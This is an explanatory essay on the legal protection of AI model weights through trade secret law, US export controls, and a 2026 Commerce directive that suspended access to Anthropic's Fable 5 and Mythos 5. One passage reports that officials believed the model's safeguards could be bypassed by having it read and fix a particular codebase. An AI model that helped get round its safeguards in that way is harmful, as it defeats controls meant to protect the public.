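Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require an author or originality. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive of the same year, the information must be valuable because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce easily meet the first requirement.

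Encryption is useful evidence that a trade secret's owner took reasonable precautions. A provider that sends only encrypted files, releases keys only to attested machines and logs every release can show a court what it did to protect the weights. Meta gave approved LLaMA applicants plaintext weights under a research licence. The licence is some evidence of precaution, but it becomes harder to argue that the precautions were reasonable as more people receive a readable copy.

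Trade secret law doesn't require unbreakable protection, so an attack like TEE.fail would not defeat a provider's claim by itself. However, Intel and AMD state publicly that their processors are not designed to withstand such attacks. A recipient's lawyer could argue that the provider failed to take reasonable care if it knew this and still put an expensive model in the recipient's building without a tamper-responsive case.

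Both laws also allow people to reverse-engineer a product they acquired lawfully. A phone's owner who reads a model out of its memory could use this as a defence. A contract that forbids extraction weakens that defence, which is one reason for a provider to include such a term in every licence.

Unlike a contract, a trade secret claim can reach a third party who knew or should have known that the weights were stolen or leaked in breach of a duty. For example, the provider would have a strong claim against a rival company that bought the weights from a bank's technician. The claim is much weaker once the files have been public for a while, because information that everyone can download is no longer secret. The provider can still sue the leaker for the loss, but it probably can't stop people who download the model later.

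### When an encrypted file leaves the country

Export controls differ from these claims in that the government enforces them, they don't depend on who owns the weights, and the provider itself can violate them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export.

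Some encrypted transfers are exempt. Under section 734.18 of the regulations, reproduced in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, which means that it stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient (or to the security boundary of each in its own country), and that no third party gets the means of decryption.
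- The encryption complies with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or its successors, with proper key management, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

If a US provider sends a bank in Frankfurt an encrypted model file that meets the conditions, the transfer is not an export, and the bank's ability to open the encrypted file is not a release. The bank can keep the file for years on that basis.

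If sending the bank the weights would need a licence, section 734.19 requires a comparable authorisation to send it the key when the sender knows that this will release the weights without authorisation. The exemption therefore lets a provider deliver the large file before getting a licence, but it doesn't remove the need for one. If the bank extracts the key itself, section 734.15 makes the bank responsible, because anyone who causes a release needs authorisation, even for a release to themselves.

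How the rules apply is less clear when the key goes only to a TEE in Frankfurt. The provider could argue that it has released nothing, because the bank never sees the weights. But the decrypted weights are running on a chip in Germany, and the exemption covers only sending, taking and storing. A provider would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking BIS. If a separate company runs the key service, the provider could also breach the ban on giving third parties the means of decryption.

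### The 2025 rule on weights and its removal

The exemption matters only if the weights need an export licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added advanced model weights to the list of controlled items as category 4E091. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export weights without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, but the rule set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad.

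The rule also covered weights produced in other countries on controlled US chips, including fine-tuned and quantised versions.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. But the rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Congress's auditors confirmed in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that it was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it.

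Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force from 19 November 2026, removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. The law firm's list of changes doesn't mention the exemption for encrypted transfers.

As of December 2026, the control list has no entry specific to model weights. A US provider can presumably send most weights to a bank in Germany without a licence. It still needs a licence for certain countries, buyers and military uses, and the government can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter.

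The November rule also affects the servers, because it requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for recipients with US headquarters. This could matter to Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company that was considering running Claude on its premises. A server owned by AWS might qualify for the exception, but one bought by Petrobras apparently would not.

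### The Fable 5 directive

BIS's power to restrict a single company by letter became important in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg article carried by News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

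The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It still complied, and disabled both models for all its customers.

The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos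 5*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The essay's main objection is that Fable 5 users receive answers to their prompts and never see the weights. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said potential access to technology is not a release.

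The government might reply that users can distil a model from its answers. The essay compares this to object code, the compiled form of a program. People can, with effort, partly reconstruct source code from object code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make giving a foreigner access to a model's answers a deemed export. A plaintiff raised the question in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order.

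These objections are much weaker when a provider distributes the weights. Sending a readable copy abroad is an export under any interpretation of the rules, and according to the essay, giving somebody access to weights is probably a release of technology. The government therefore has the clearest authority over shared weights, but orders covering them are also the hardest to carry out.

### Carrying out such an order

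Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could comply with the letter within hours. The table shows what a provider could do if it received a similar letter about a model that customers run elsewhere.

| Where the model is | What the provider can do | When use ends |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's or cloud partner's servers | Disable the model | The same day |
| Connected customer machine with protected weights | Send a stop order and refuse new permissions | At once if the customer lets the order through, otherwise when the permission expires |
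| Disconnected customer machine with protected weights | Withhold permissions and updates, and ask the customer to stop | When the permission expires, or when the customer chooses if it has no expiry date |
| Anywhere, as plaintext weights | Ask people to delete them | Possibly never |

Even on hosted servers, the provider can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that requests could reach the models through their internal tools, automated agents and other products built on Claude. The person behind such a request may not have an Anthropic account. A key broker would have the same difficulty with a machine in a US bank, because an attestation describes the hardware and software but not the nationalities of the bank's employees. The broker could enforce the 26 June version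 much more easily, because it could match a list of approved organisations to a list of approved servers.

If the provider delivered the model to a machine in Frankfurt before the letter arrived, the export has already happened. A transfer within a foreign country means a change of user or use, so a bank that keeps using the model as before may not be making one. The order might therefore not cover the existing copy.

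Expiring permissions would give the government more control than a permanent key, which never needs renewal. BIS's rules treat a key that renews a software licence like the software itself, and a new export licence requirement applies to keys issued after it is imposed. If weights count as software, each renewal would need the government's approval once the letter arrived. Without it, a provider that issues thirty-day permissions would have to stop renewing them, and the bank would lose the model within a month. If weights count as technology, the separate rule on decryption keys might have the same effect.

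Even if the machine is disconnected, the Commerce Department could write to the bank directly, because US export rules apply to US-origin items wherever they are. A bank that does business in the United States would probably comply, and an inspector could visit to check that it had.

If the weights are in plaintext, an order can still deter a company with something to lose from passing them on. But it doesn't reveal everyone who has a copy, and someone outside the United States who downloaded the model anonymously has little reason to obey. A leak may also weaken the government's legal position, because the export regulations exclude published software and information. That exclusion may not apply to a leaked model, since the provider never agreed to publish it, but the files would spread further before a court decided.
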